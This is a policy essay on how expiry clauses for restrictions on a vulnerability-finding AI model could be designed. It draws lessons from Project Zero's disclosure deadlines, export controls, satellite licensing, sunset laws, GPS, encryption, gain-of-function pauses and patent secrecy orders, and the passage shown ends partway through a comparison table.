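As Schneier complained, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for Glasswing's results. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know that either without the unreleased data. AISI's independent tests show that Mythos was unusually good at attacking simulated networks, but they don't show how many real flaws it found.

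Anthropic worries that attackers could use the details of flaws before users install the fixes. That is a good reason to withhold the location of an open flaw, but a much weaker reason to withhold when maintainers received reports and released patches, or the details of flaws that nearly everyone has fixed.

A developer can also make a delayed disclosure easier to check. On the day it finds a flaw, it can publish a cryptographic hash of its report, which is a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal the contents. When it later publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the code to verify that the same text existed on the earlier date. A maintainer or outside expert still has to confirm that the flaw was real and serious.

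Independent checks matter because a developer can profit from either verdict. A finding that the window is still open gives the developer a reason to keep its strongest model for approved customers and to ask for rules on competitors, while a finding that it has closed lets the developer sell the model to everyone. Software makers may also exaggerate their progress on patches to reassure customers, and security companies may exaggerate the danger to sell their products.

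Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, could measure capabilities, but they need developers' cooperation to test closed models before release. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testing was complete, according to TechRadar. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said his government had since worked with the White House to keep AISI's access. Any institute can download and test open-weight models without permission, so it can check what attackers are able to download even if it loses access to the models that companies are holding back.

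No single organization can see how exposed everyone is. Outsiders can check patches in open-source code and scan the internet for machines running old software, but they can't see equipment inside a private network. Insurers know which customers suffered losses and may know what protections they had, but have commercial reasons to keep this private. Hospitals and utilities know their own systems best, but may not want regulators to know how many remain unpatched.

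A national agency such as the NCSC is probably best placed to combine this evidence, since it already collects attack reports and has no model to sell, but its data depend largely on what victims choose to report. A planned British law would require essential services, including health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would give the NCSC a more complete count, but reports would probably jump when the law took effect, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

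## How would an expiry clause for an AI limit work?

An expiry clause specifies when a limit ends, who can extend it, and what happens if nobody acts. Even if the NCSC could reliably measure how many British hospitals a new model would expose to attack, someone would still have to decide in advance how that number should affect the limit.

### Four ways to end a limit

Take an invented limit on a model that writes exploits. Its authors could choose among four designs:

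- Fixed date: the limit ends after 12 months.
- Milestone: the limit ends when 90 percent of hospitals can withstand a set of test attacks.
- Whichever comes first: the limit ends when hospitals reach the milestone, or after 12 months if they haven't.
- Renewal: the limit ends after 12 months unless its supporters prove that hospitals still need it. They can win at most two extensions of six months each.

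The table shows the month each limit ends, assuming that officials measure correctly and that supporters win a renewal whenever hospitals aren't ready.

| Design | Hospitals ready in month 8 | Hospitals ready in month 20 | Hospitals never ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Milestone | 8 | 20 | Never |
| Whichever comes first | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Renewal | 12 | 24 | 24 |

A fixed expiry date is easy to understand and hard to evade, but the people setting it must guess how long defenders will need when they know least about it. If a limit expires after 12 months and hospitals need 20 to prepare, they face attackers for eight months before they are ready. The public waits four months unnecessarily if hospitals need only eight.

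A milestone avoids both mistakes, but only if someone declares it met, and officials have reason to delay. People will blame them for an attack that follows the end of a limit, but rarely for a product that the limit prevented, so ordering another survey will always seem prudent. Approved companies that profit from scarce access may also dispute the measurements. And if too many hospitals depend on equipment they can't protect or replace, they will never reach the milestone.

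Ending the limit at the fixed date or the milestone, whichever comes first, caps its length but leaves hospitals exposed for the same eight months as the fixed date alone. It also lets a slow software supplier wait for the date instead of doing the work. Ending the limit at whichever comes later would guarantee that hospitals were ready, but the limit might never end.

Renewal lets people use what they have learned since the limit began to decide whether to extend it. But supporters may win every extension as a matter of routine, or a deadlocked government may let the limit lapse before hospitals are ready.

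### Loosening a limit in steps

A limit can end in stages. Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose three levels of access (promote, manage, and deny by default) based on how dangerous a capability is. Because the danger from a given capability falls as defenses improve, access to it could move over time from deny by default to manage, and then to promote.

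| Level | Who could use the exploit-writing model | What would trigger the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | Makers of widely used software and a few infrastructure operators | Month 6, or earlier if the makers have fixed the serious flaws they found |
| Manage access | Vetted security teams, including those at hospitals and utilities | Month 12, or earlier if hospitals and utilities withstand the test attacks |
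| Promote access | Everyone, with extra help for defenders who lag behind | None |

Each step needs its own date, or the limit can get stuck halfway. Anthropic's October program resembles the middle level without a date.

The steps also produce evidence about misuse. If vetted users misuse the model in month 7, the developer can return to the stricter level, as long as the model runs only on its own computers. It can't withdraw the weights once it has published them, so an open-weight release would have to come last.

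Ee and colleagues want defenders to have access even at the strictest level, a requirement that the June 2026 export controls would have failed.

Permission alone may not help much at the final level. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a county hospital might be allowed to use it but unable to afford it. They propose that the government also develop cheaper defensive systems. They also warn that a restricted model is a valuable target for thieves. If someone steals and publishes the weights, the limit should end early, because it would then mainly restrict people who obey it.

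### The 90-day disclosure deadline

Security researchers already set expiry dates for keeping dangerous information secret. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, keeps the details of a flaw secret while the software's maker works on a fix. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, the maker has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If the maker has no patch by day 90, the team publishes the details anyway.

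The maker can get a 14-day grace period only if it commits to releasing the fix within that time (Google Project Zero, 2019). This is a small-scale example of a renewal that the party seeking it has to justify.

In 2020 the team tried a fixed date, publishing on day 90 no matter how early the patch came out. This rewarded fast patching, since a patch on day 10 gave users 80 days to install it before publication, while a patch on day 85 gave them five. Willis (2021) describes the switch to the present rule, which rewards speed less but guarantees users 30 days to install a patch.

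Google (2015) thought deadlines made repairs faster. Makers had fixed 85 percent of 154 repaired flaws within 90 days, and 95 percent of the 73 that Project Zero had both reported and seen fixed since October 1, 2014. But Google was writing in February 2015 and left out flaws that were still open, so no flaw in the newer group could have taken even five months to fix. That group would look fast whether or not deadlines work.

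Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, published fuller data, in which makers took an average of 67 days to release a fix for flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days for flaws reported in 2021. The 90-day deadline applied throughout, so it can't explain the improvement by itself. The combined average for Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux, which Schoen lists separately, fell only from about 68 days to 59. The average for all other makers fell from 63 days to 29, but they had only 14 flaws in 2021, and Schoen warns that the team may just have examined different products.

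Of 346 flaws that makers eventually fixed, 52 were still open at the 90-day deadline. Makers fixed 34 of those during the 14-day grace period that followed. At their average pace over the first 90 days, they would have fixed about 13. Work on a fix may naturally speed up near the end, but a jump that large suggests that some makers were working to the deadline.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many days the deadline saves. Schoen also points out that makers may treat Project Zero's reports as unusually urgent, because they trust the team and know it will publish.

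The same threat may do little to speed up overloaded volunteers. A company can move engineers onto an urgent report, but a volunteer with fifty urgent reports may have no one to help. Project Zero sent 376 reports under this deadline in three years. Anthropic follows a similar rule, publishing after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch, and had sent open-source maintainers more than 5,000 reports by November 2026.

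A software maker that misses Project Zero's deadline is embarrassed by its own delay, but when an AI limit ends too early, hospitals suffer for delays that may be their suppliers' fault. An expiry date would put more pressure on suppliers if the same law required them to finish specific repairs by then.

Project Zero also makes its deadlines public without helping attackers. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, it names the maker, the product and the date the 90 days run out within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details. Officials could do the same for an AI limit by publicly naming the restricted capability and the end date when the limit begins.

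### A one-year export control on AI software

Since 2012 the US Commerce Department has had a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent classification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) explains how it works. The bureau, which runs the department's export controls, can add an item if the Defense and State Departments agree that it warrants control, for example because it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The control lasts a year, after which the item drops to the least restrictive class of export rules unless officials extend the control or make it permanent.

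The bureau used this category for AI software in January 2020. The software helped people train a neural network to recognize objects such as vehicles and houses in satellite images. Exporters needed a license to send it anywhere except Canada.

Officials may extend such a control twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked other countries to adopt it too. The government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The group didn't formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the department extended the control in January 2021. The group then had too little time for the proposal in 2021, and the department extended the control again in January 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

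Extending the control for a fourth year would have required the Under Secretary to determine that it served national security or foreign policy. The official list, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* (2025), still gives January 6, 2023 as the end date and records no later change, so the control seems to have lapsed by default.

The three-year cap worked, since the limit apparently ended without anyone having to campaign against it. The renewals worked less well. To renew the control, the government had to show that it had made a proposal to other countries, and it justified a third year in its 2022 notice by citing the slow talks. It offered no new evidence that the software was still dangerous or that foreign companies couldn't supply it. The control was planned for one year but lasted three because of delays unrelated to the software.

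An AI clause could usefully copy the requirement that officials do some work before asking for an extension. They might have to show that they had funded repairs or tested hospitals. They should also have to present evidence about the danger, because otherwise a government could get extensions for this work alone.

The official list also contains an epoxy designed to hide electronic components from X-rays, though its temporary control was due to end in November 2016. Readers have to compare dates to work out that an entry no longer applies. A cautious company might keep obeying an expired restriction, so officials should announce when a limit has ended and delete it from the list.

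### Temporary limits on satellite images

The rules for American commercial remote sensing satellites come closest to a full expiry clause. Until 2020, the government tried to control each satellite's security risk "in perpetuity," however fast the industry moved, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). NOAA, which licenses these satellites, then adopted rules that sort them by what customers can already buy.

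A satellite is in Tier 1 if foreign companies already offer substantially the same data, and in Tier 2 if only American license holders do. Tier 3 satellites can collect data nobody else sells. Only Tier 3 licenses can carry the temporary restrictions, and a satellite moves to a lower tier when foreign companies start offering comparable data.

Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2022) gives the procedure:

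1. The Secretary of Defense or State proposes a restriction lasting no more than a year. The year starts when the government gets data good enough to judge what the satellite can do.
2. Ninety days before the restriction ends, the Commerce Department asks both secretaries whether they need more time. They have 30 days to answer.
3. A secretary who wants an extension must justify it, with reference to whether the risk is specific and compelling, and whether the government could deal with it in some less restrictive way.
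4. The company gets at least 60 days' notice that officials are seeking an extension.
5. Each extension lasts at most a year. After two, only a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or State can keep the restriction alive.

Starting the clock when evaluators get usable data is a good idea for AI. Otherwise, a developer could withhold a model from testers for five months of a six-month limit, leaving officials one month to learn what it could do.

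On July 19, 2023, the first set of restrictions reached the three-year cap, and NOAA removed 39 of them. For certain types of imaging, restrictions that had applied worldwide now covered less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface. All the temporary restrictions on one kind of radar imaging also ended. The Secretary of Defense kept a few others and must justify them again each year.

The agency was reporting its own success, but it did give up restrictions it could have tried to keep. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the outcome showed "a healthy process," since the Defense Department hadn't made a compelling case for keeping them. The agency wrote each restriction for a particular company and published no detailed list of those it had removed, so outsiders know that 39 ended but can't tell whether the few it kept were the most important.

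The burden of proof is also lighter than it looks, because the Commerce Department has to accept the Defense or State Department's own conclusions about the risk when officials first impose a restriction. A stricter clause would require someone who hadn't asked for the limit to review the evidence.

For satellites, the Office of Space Commerce says that the three years gave the government time to develop "mitigations." The government could do much of that work itself, for instance by hiding military equipment from view, and it bore the consequences if it wasted the time. But an agency that restricts an AI model has to rely on thousands of hospitals and utilities to prepare, and it can't order most of them to do so without new powers.

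### Do sunset laws end anything?

Legislatures have used sunset clauses for much broader measures. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended the practice as suited to newly recognized risks, because legislators know little when they first respond and can decide again once they have learned more. This benefit depends on legislators actually reconsidering the law when it comes up for renewal.

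The USA PATRIOT Act at first seems a discouraging example of an expiry clause. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

The other two got new expiry dates. One of them let the government demand business records, and officials used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013. When the provision next came up for renewal in 2015, it lapsed for a day before Congress renewed it with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, after the two chambers failed to agree on a renewal. The sunset gave critics a vote that they would otherwise have had to fight for, although it didn't expose the program.

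The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 is more like a limit that lasts until defenses improve. It bans guns that are harder for a metal detector to pick up than 3.7 ounces of steel, but allows for a lower threshold if better detectors can pick up less metal. The act also called for research on airport scanners, and the ban was due to expire after ten years.

Congress renewed the Undetectable Firearms Act in 1998, 2003 and 2013, and again after that, and its detection standard is still based on 3.7 ounces of steel. The renewals weren't necessarily careless, because while detectors improved, 3D printers also made it possible to produce a plastic gun at home. Renewal also placed little burden on people, since few had a lawful use for an undetectable gun. A limit on a widely useful AI model would face much more opposition.

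The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had the opposite problem, because it expired without legislators deciding that it was no longer needed. The act protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats with each other and with the government. It lapsed after ten years, at the end of September 2025, on the same night as the government's funding. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reports that legislators had tried several times to extend it.

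Congress then revived the law for a few months at a time. An extension on November 12 ran to January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). After another brief lapse, Congress retroactively renewed the law in February (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). In September, another stopgap extended it to December 11. Senator Rand Paul, who wants the law to address free speech, is the main obstacle to a longer renewal, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the law renewed through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

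Computer Weekly judged that the first lapse had little effect on how much information companies shared. Another lapse could do more damage, because industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities quickly, depends on the law's protections. An expiry date on a defensive measure can therefore lengthen the defense lead time for everyone.

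An accidental lapse would be worse for an AI limit than for this law. Congress could restore the companies' legal protection retroactively, but it couldn't make people return a model they had downloaded during the gap.

These cases are too few and too different to yield a success rate. Still, the satellite and software controls ended at a cap that officials could exceed only by making a special determination or request. Congress attached renewal of the information-sharing law to funding bills it had to pass anyway, so renewal depended on the budget calendar. An AI limit would work better with its own deadline and a separate vote.

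### A specimen clause

The following clause combines these lessons. The numbers are invented, and an annex would have to define the capability and the tests.

> 1. Until this order ends, developers may provide the capability described in the annex only to approved defenders. After six months, every vetted security team qualifies for approval.
> 2. The order ends 12 months after evaluators receive access to the model.
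> 3. The order ends earlier if the testing agency finds that 90 percent of a random sample of hospitals and utilities withstand the test attacks, or that the public can download a model with equivalent capability.
> 4. The minister may ask the review panel for a six-month extension, at most twice. The minister must publish the evidence and show that the extension passes the renewal test.
> 5. If the panel has not decided by the end date, the order continues for 14 days and then ends.
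> 6. Only the legislature may extend the order further, in a separate vote.
> 7. The minister publishes the capability, the end date and the number of approved users within a week, and announces when the order has ended.

Paragraph 3 needs the most careful drafting, because a model such as GLM-5.3 may match Mythos in only some skills. The annex could list the skills to compare, much as the satellite rules compare images by features such as resolution and how often a satellite can collect them.

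A download trigger will sometimes end the order while hospitals are still exposed. By then, however, attackers can use another downloadable model, so keeping the order in force would mostly withhold a useful tool from defenders who hadn't been approved to use it.

The 14 days in paragraph 5 guard against an accidental lapse, and the period is deliberately too short to be worth exploiting. If the order stayed in force until the panel decided, a minister could extend it indefinitely by submitting large volumes of evidence.

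### When should the panel renew?

The panel could use a simple test. Let *p* be the probability that defenses are unready, *H* the expected harm of releasing the model while they are, and *C* the cost of six more months' delay. The panel should renew if

p × H > C

Suppose delay costs $400 million, and release would cause $2 billion of harm if hospitals are unready. If there is a 30 percent chance that they are unready, the expected harm is $600 million, which is more than the cost of delay, so the panel renews the limit. Six months later, new tests have cut the chance to 15 percent. The expected harm is now $300 million, so the limit ends. With these figures, the panel should renew whenever the chance is above 20 percent, which is the cost of delay (*C*) divided by the harm (*H*).

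The test counts only harm that the delay would prevent. If hospitals are making slow progress, releasing the model in six months might still cause $1.5 billion of harm, compared with $2 billion if it were released now. The extension would then prevent only $500 million of harm. At a 30 percent probability, the expected benefit is $150 million, which is less than the delay costs. A government that lets defenders waste the first year will therefore have more trouble winning a second. The expected benefit is also smaller if attackers are likely to get an equivalent model elsewhere during the extension.

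The cost of delay includes harm from attacks as well as lost sales. A hospital without approval can't use the model to find flaws in its own systems, and attackers will exploit some of those flaws. If these attacks cause $250 million of additional harm, the cost of delay in the original example rises to $650 million, and the panel should let the limit end.

When estimates are uncertain, the result depends on the burden of proof. If experts put the chance that hospitals are unready somewhere between 10 and 40 percent, a neutral panel might take the midpoint, 25 percent, calculate an expected harm of $500 million, and renew the limit. A panel that puts the burden on the minister might use the lowest credible figure, 10 percent, calculate $200 million, and let the limit end. Because both panels have the same evidence and formula, the clause has to specify which standard applies.

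The test works poorly for rare catastrophes because its result can depend on a difference in probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a biological model might help someone start a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. If the chance of this after an unprepared release is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion. At one in 100,000, it is $100 million. With a 30 percent chance that defenses are unready and a $400 million cost of delay, the test supports renewal only under the first estimate. A panel that believes that estimate will probably believe it again at each six-month review.

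The formula also sets no limit on the number of renewals. If defenses never improve but the harm prevented by delay keeps outweighing its downsides, each extension passes for the same reason as the last. The cap in the specimen clause would then force a release that is harmful under the test, unless the legislature votes to prevent it. By that point, the claim that defenders only need more time would have failed three times, and supporters would have to defend the limit as a lasting restriction.

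## Were earlier security restrictions lifted, and what lifted them?

The American satellite and software controls ended when they reached a cap, regardless of whether security had improved. The case for a temporary AI limit depends on a more specific prediction, that defenders will make progress and officials will then lift the restriction. Governments and scientists have also restricted positioning signals, encryption, virus research and patents on security grounds. We can test the prediction against each case by checking whether the restriction ended and whether better defenses were the reason.

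### GPS: a restriction with a replacement

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver calculates its position by timing radio signals from satellites. The US military built the system and didn't want enemies to aim weapons with it, so it added a changing error to the civilian signal. This feature, called Selective Availability, put civilian positions off by up to about 100 meters. Military receivers had codes that removed the error.

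According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a government briefing, the military began deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals in March 1990. By September it had set the error to zero for the war against Iraq, and it didn't restore the error until July 1991. The military had too few of its own receivers, so many American soldiers were carrying civilian ones, which the error would have made less accurate.

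Civilians also found a way around the error that the US government deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. A ground station at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard, itself part of the government, built a network of such stations for ships.

The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) announced that the government intended to end Selective Availability within a decade, while giving the armed forces enough time and resources to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide every year whether to continue it. The Defense Department also had to develop other ways to stop enemies from using GPS. Its main alternative was regional denial, which meant blocking the civilian signal around a war zone but not elsewhere.

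Declassified memos from the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) show how officials made the first yearly decision. In April 2000, Defense Secretary William Cohen recommended ending the restriction as soon as possible because it had "minimal military utility" and civilians would gain much more from accurate signals. White House staff added that GPS-guided enemy weapons had not appeared as expected, and that the military had shown it could block GPS regionally. They admitted the decision carried some risk, but every agency supported it. The military set the error to zero on the night of May 1, six years before the ten-year deadline.

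This case is the closest match to a limit that ends when defenses are ready. The policy gave defenders time to build a substitute, regional denial, and officials lifted the restriction soon after it worked. But nobody had written down how well regional denial had to work, so there was no strict milestone. Officials had a goal and a latest end date, and each year they used their judgment to decide whether to keep the restriction.

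Officials also had other motives. The memo to President Clinton said the decision might influence European governments, which were considering their own satellite system, Galileo, and that the administration hoped to discourage them. Europe built Galileo anyway. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) gave several competing explanations, including that Clinton wanted to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. Regional denial probably made it easier for the Defense Department to agree. But if few enemies were using GPS to aim weapons, the department might have agreed without it.

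The decision was also easy to reverse. Clinton ordered the military to do nothing that would prevent it from switching the error back on. An early draft of the memo kept that option in case national interests were threatened, while the final version referred to an "unlikely event" and an unanticipated threat. In September 2007, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add the error. According to *Selective Availability*, a government web page, this made the 2000 decision permanent and removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users.

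An open-weight release could not be reversed in this way. The GPS restriction was also simpler than most AI limits would be, because the military imposed it, built the substitute and judged whether the substitute worked, without having to wait for hospitals and utilities.

### Encryption: a restriction that others made pointless

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and an eavesdropper with no better method has to try every possible key. There are 2ⁿ possible keys of *n* bits, so finding a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as much work as finding a 40-bit key.

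American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government treated strong encryption as a weapon. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. The restriction helped eavesdroppers by withholding a defensive technology. A foreign bank using 40-bit software had messages that were easier for American spies to read, but also easier for thieves. Many Americans got weak software too, because companies preferred to sell one version everywhere.

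At the end of 1996, the Clinton administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years, under six-month licenses, if they promised to develop key recovery. In key recovery, someone keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority. Companies had to show progress to renew their licenses. After two years, they would no longer be allowed to export 56-bit products without key recovery.

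The exemption, rather than the restriction, had an expiry date, so the rules would get stricter if nobody acted. That left it to exporters to act, but foreign customers had little reason to buy encryption products when the American government might get the keys. In September 1998, a few months before the exemption was due to end, the administration dropped key recovery as a condition for exporting 56-bit products.

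By then, 56 bits offered much less protection. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, demonstrated a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and could test about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Fixed thresholds go out of date as computers improve, which officials also found with export limits on powerful computers.

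In January 2000, the government let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. It kept some licensing and reporting duties, along with the ban on exports to seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. The government gave up the limits on key length, but parts of the encryption control system still exist.

One of three common explanations for the end of the controls is that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. PGP, a free American program, had also been spreading around the world since 1991. This explains why the controls became less effective, but not why they ended when they did, since foreigners had been able to get strong encryption for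 years.

Commercial pressure explains the timing better. As people began to shop and bank over the internet, encryption became part of ordinary software, and American companies could lose an entire sale because a product's encryption was weak. By 1999, more than 250 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case that the rules drove customers away without keeping strong encryption from criminals.

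The government also faced a legal risk. In May 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that requiring Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program violated his freedom of speech. But the court withdrew that ruling in September to rehear the case, two weeks after the White House announced the new policy. Litigation probably helps explain why the 2000 rules were generous to people who published source code. It explains less about the rules for ordinary commercial products, where free-speech claims were weaker.

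None of these explanations involves spies or police learning to cope with encryption. The White House did propose $80 million for an FBI center to help the police deal with encrypted evidence, but it did so along with the decision to relax the controls, and didn't wait to see whether the center worked. The restriction ended because it had become costly and ineffective. In the specimen clause for an AI limit, the comparable trigger ends the order once the public can download an equivalent model.

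The weak software also stayed in use after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. Engineers had kept the old option so old products would still work.

### Influenza: three pauses with different endings

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Experiments that give a virus new abilities like this are called gain-of-function research.

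People feared that a terrorist might read the papers and copy the virus, or that the virus might escape from a laboratory by accident. Withholding the methods makes an attack harder but doesn't stop an accident. Better laboratories prevent accidents, but someone else could still use the published recipe, so only vaccines would help with both of these risks.

In December 2011, an American advisory board that feared an attack asked two journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat flu experiments. It reversed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about their benefits, and both papers appeared by June. Defenses against a flu attack had not improved in those three months, but the board had changed its judgment of the risks and benefits.

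The pause in laboratory work lasted longer. On January 20, 2012, about 40 flu researchers promised to stop this kind of H5N1 research for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and let governments consider its risks. They ended the pause on January 23, 2013, after 369 days. By then, the World Health Organization had published laboratory safety guidance, and several countries had decided their conditions for allowing the research. The researchers told colleagues who depended on US funding to wait a little longer, because the US government hadn't finished its rules.

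The 60-day pause lasted six times as long as planned, although nobody had the legal power to enforce it. New safety guidance, which is a form of defensive progress against accidents, helped to end the pause. But the researchers decided for themselves when to resume, and many of them wanted to do the experiments.

Concern about accidents was the main reason for the next pause. In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October, the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It set no end date, but said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new framework began requiring a panel of officials to review the riskiest proposals before they could be funded.

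This pause did have a condition for ending, which the government met by adopting a procedure. That is much easier to check than whether laboratories have become safer. The panel then reviewed only a handful of projects. The framework also did nothing to help the public survive an outbreak. When Covid-19 appeared two years later, most countries were badly prepared for it, whatever its origin.

Restrictions returned in 2025. A stricter oversight policy was due to take effect on May 6, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order giving his science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research." In September, Reason (2025) reported that the office had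 missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, saw no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist a vaccine, if the research could also seriously harm society. The ban has no expiry date. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban continues unless they change it.

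Research that might produce such an outcome can get funding once an independent panel confirms that it doesn't fall under the ban. This research remains suspended until agencies have published their own rules and set up the review process. The policy gives them up to 180 days, until January 16, 2027. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed in July that work identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had set its requirements.

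The suspension depends on a milestone that only the government can reach. Scientists can't end the suspension sooner by improving their laboratories, and officials lose little if they are late again. An AI order that lasted "until the testing agency has set up its tests" would have the same flaw unless it also had an expiry date.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of such research, welcomes the ban and says it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The US government therefore can't fund work that researchers agreed in 2012 to stop for 60 days, and no date is set for changing this. The policy doesn't yet prohibit the same work when it is privately funded; that would take further legal action. It also permits purely computational design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government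 list of concern is involved.

Fear of accidents still explains much of the policy, but the policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern and requires cybersecurity plans. These rules are partly meant to guard against hostile governments and thieves. Making laboratories safer wouldn't address that concern, so a pause based on both fears needs an ending condition for each.

### Patents: renewal every year, almost without exception

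An American patent application must explain an invention well enough for another expert to make it, and the patent office normally publishes the explanation. During both world wars, the government had temporary powers to order inventors to keep dangerous inventions secret. The patent office lifted 6,575 wartime orders after 1945, according to the online encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, but nearly 2,400 orders were in force by 1951.

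The remaining wartime orders would have ended automatically with a peace treaty with Japan, a clear condition that was about to be met. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, identifies this as part of the reason Congress replaced the law with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which extended the power to issue such orders into peacetime.

Under the act, an agency such as the Navy can have the patent office keep an application secret if disclosure would harm national security. In peacetime, each order lasts a year unless the agency renews it. During wars and national emergencies, orders stay in force without renewal. The emergency that President Truman declared during the Korean War formally lasted until 1978, so the annual expiry date had no effect for most of the act's first three decades.

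The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, publishes the patent office's counts. In Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, the figures for recent fiscal years, which end on September 30, are:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
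| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

The new and rescinded orders account for the whole change in the total from one year to the next. So no orders appear to have lapsed because an agency forgot or declined to renew them, unless the office counts those as rescinded. All 5,915 existing orders stayed in force in 2021. Over the five years, the government rescinded about 16 orders a year. At that rate, it would need 400 years to rescind the orders in force at the end of 2024, even if it issued no more. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, gives a still higher total of 6,543 for 2025.

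Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were of a less severe type that mainly controls exports, and others required full classification. Most cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who may not want to publish. A high renewal rate could mean that agencies are careless, or that most of the inventions are weapons parts that remain dangerous however much defenses improve. The agencies don't publish their reasons for renewing or rescinding an order, so outsiders can't tell which is true.

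The procedure gives agencies little reason to end secrecy. The agency that wants secrecy also decides whether the need continues, and no independent panel checks its evidence. An inventor can petition the patent office and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor points out that inventors may not know why the government chose their application. The current list of sensitive subjects is secret, but a list from 1971 included solar generators and inflatable boats.

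Inventors can also ask for compensation, but a congressional report in 1980 found this right "more illusory than real." Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. If agencies had to pay the real cost of every renewal from their own budgets, they would have a reason to look for orders to drop.

An AI limit might face more opposition than a patent secrecy order, because thousands of people would know what they were missing. A secrecy order affects a few people and forbids them to describe the invention. But a limit on an unreleased model could face nearly as little opposition, since the public can't easily miss a capability it has never used.

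### The cases compared

| Restriction | Stated reason | Expiry term | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS Selective Availability | Deny enemies accurate positions | Intended end by 2006, with yearly decisions from 2000 | 10 years, with a break | Regional denial, a low threat and civilian benefits |
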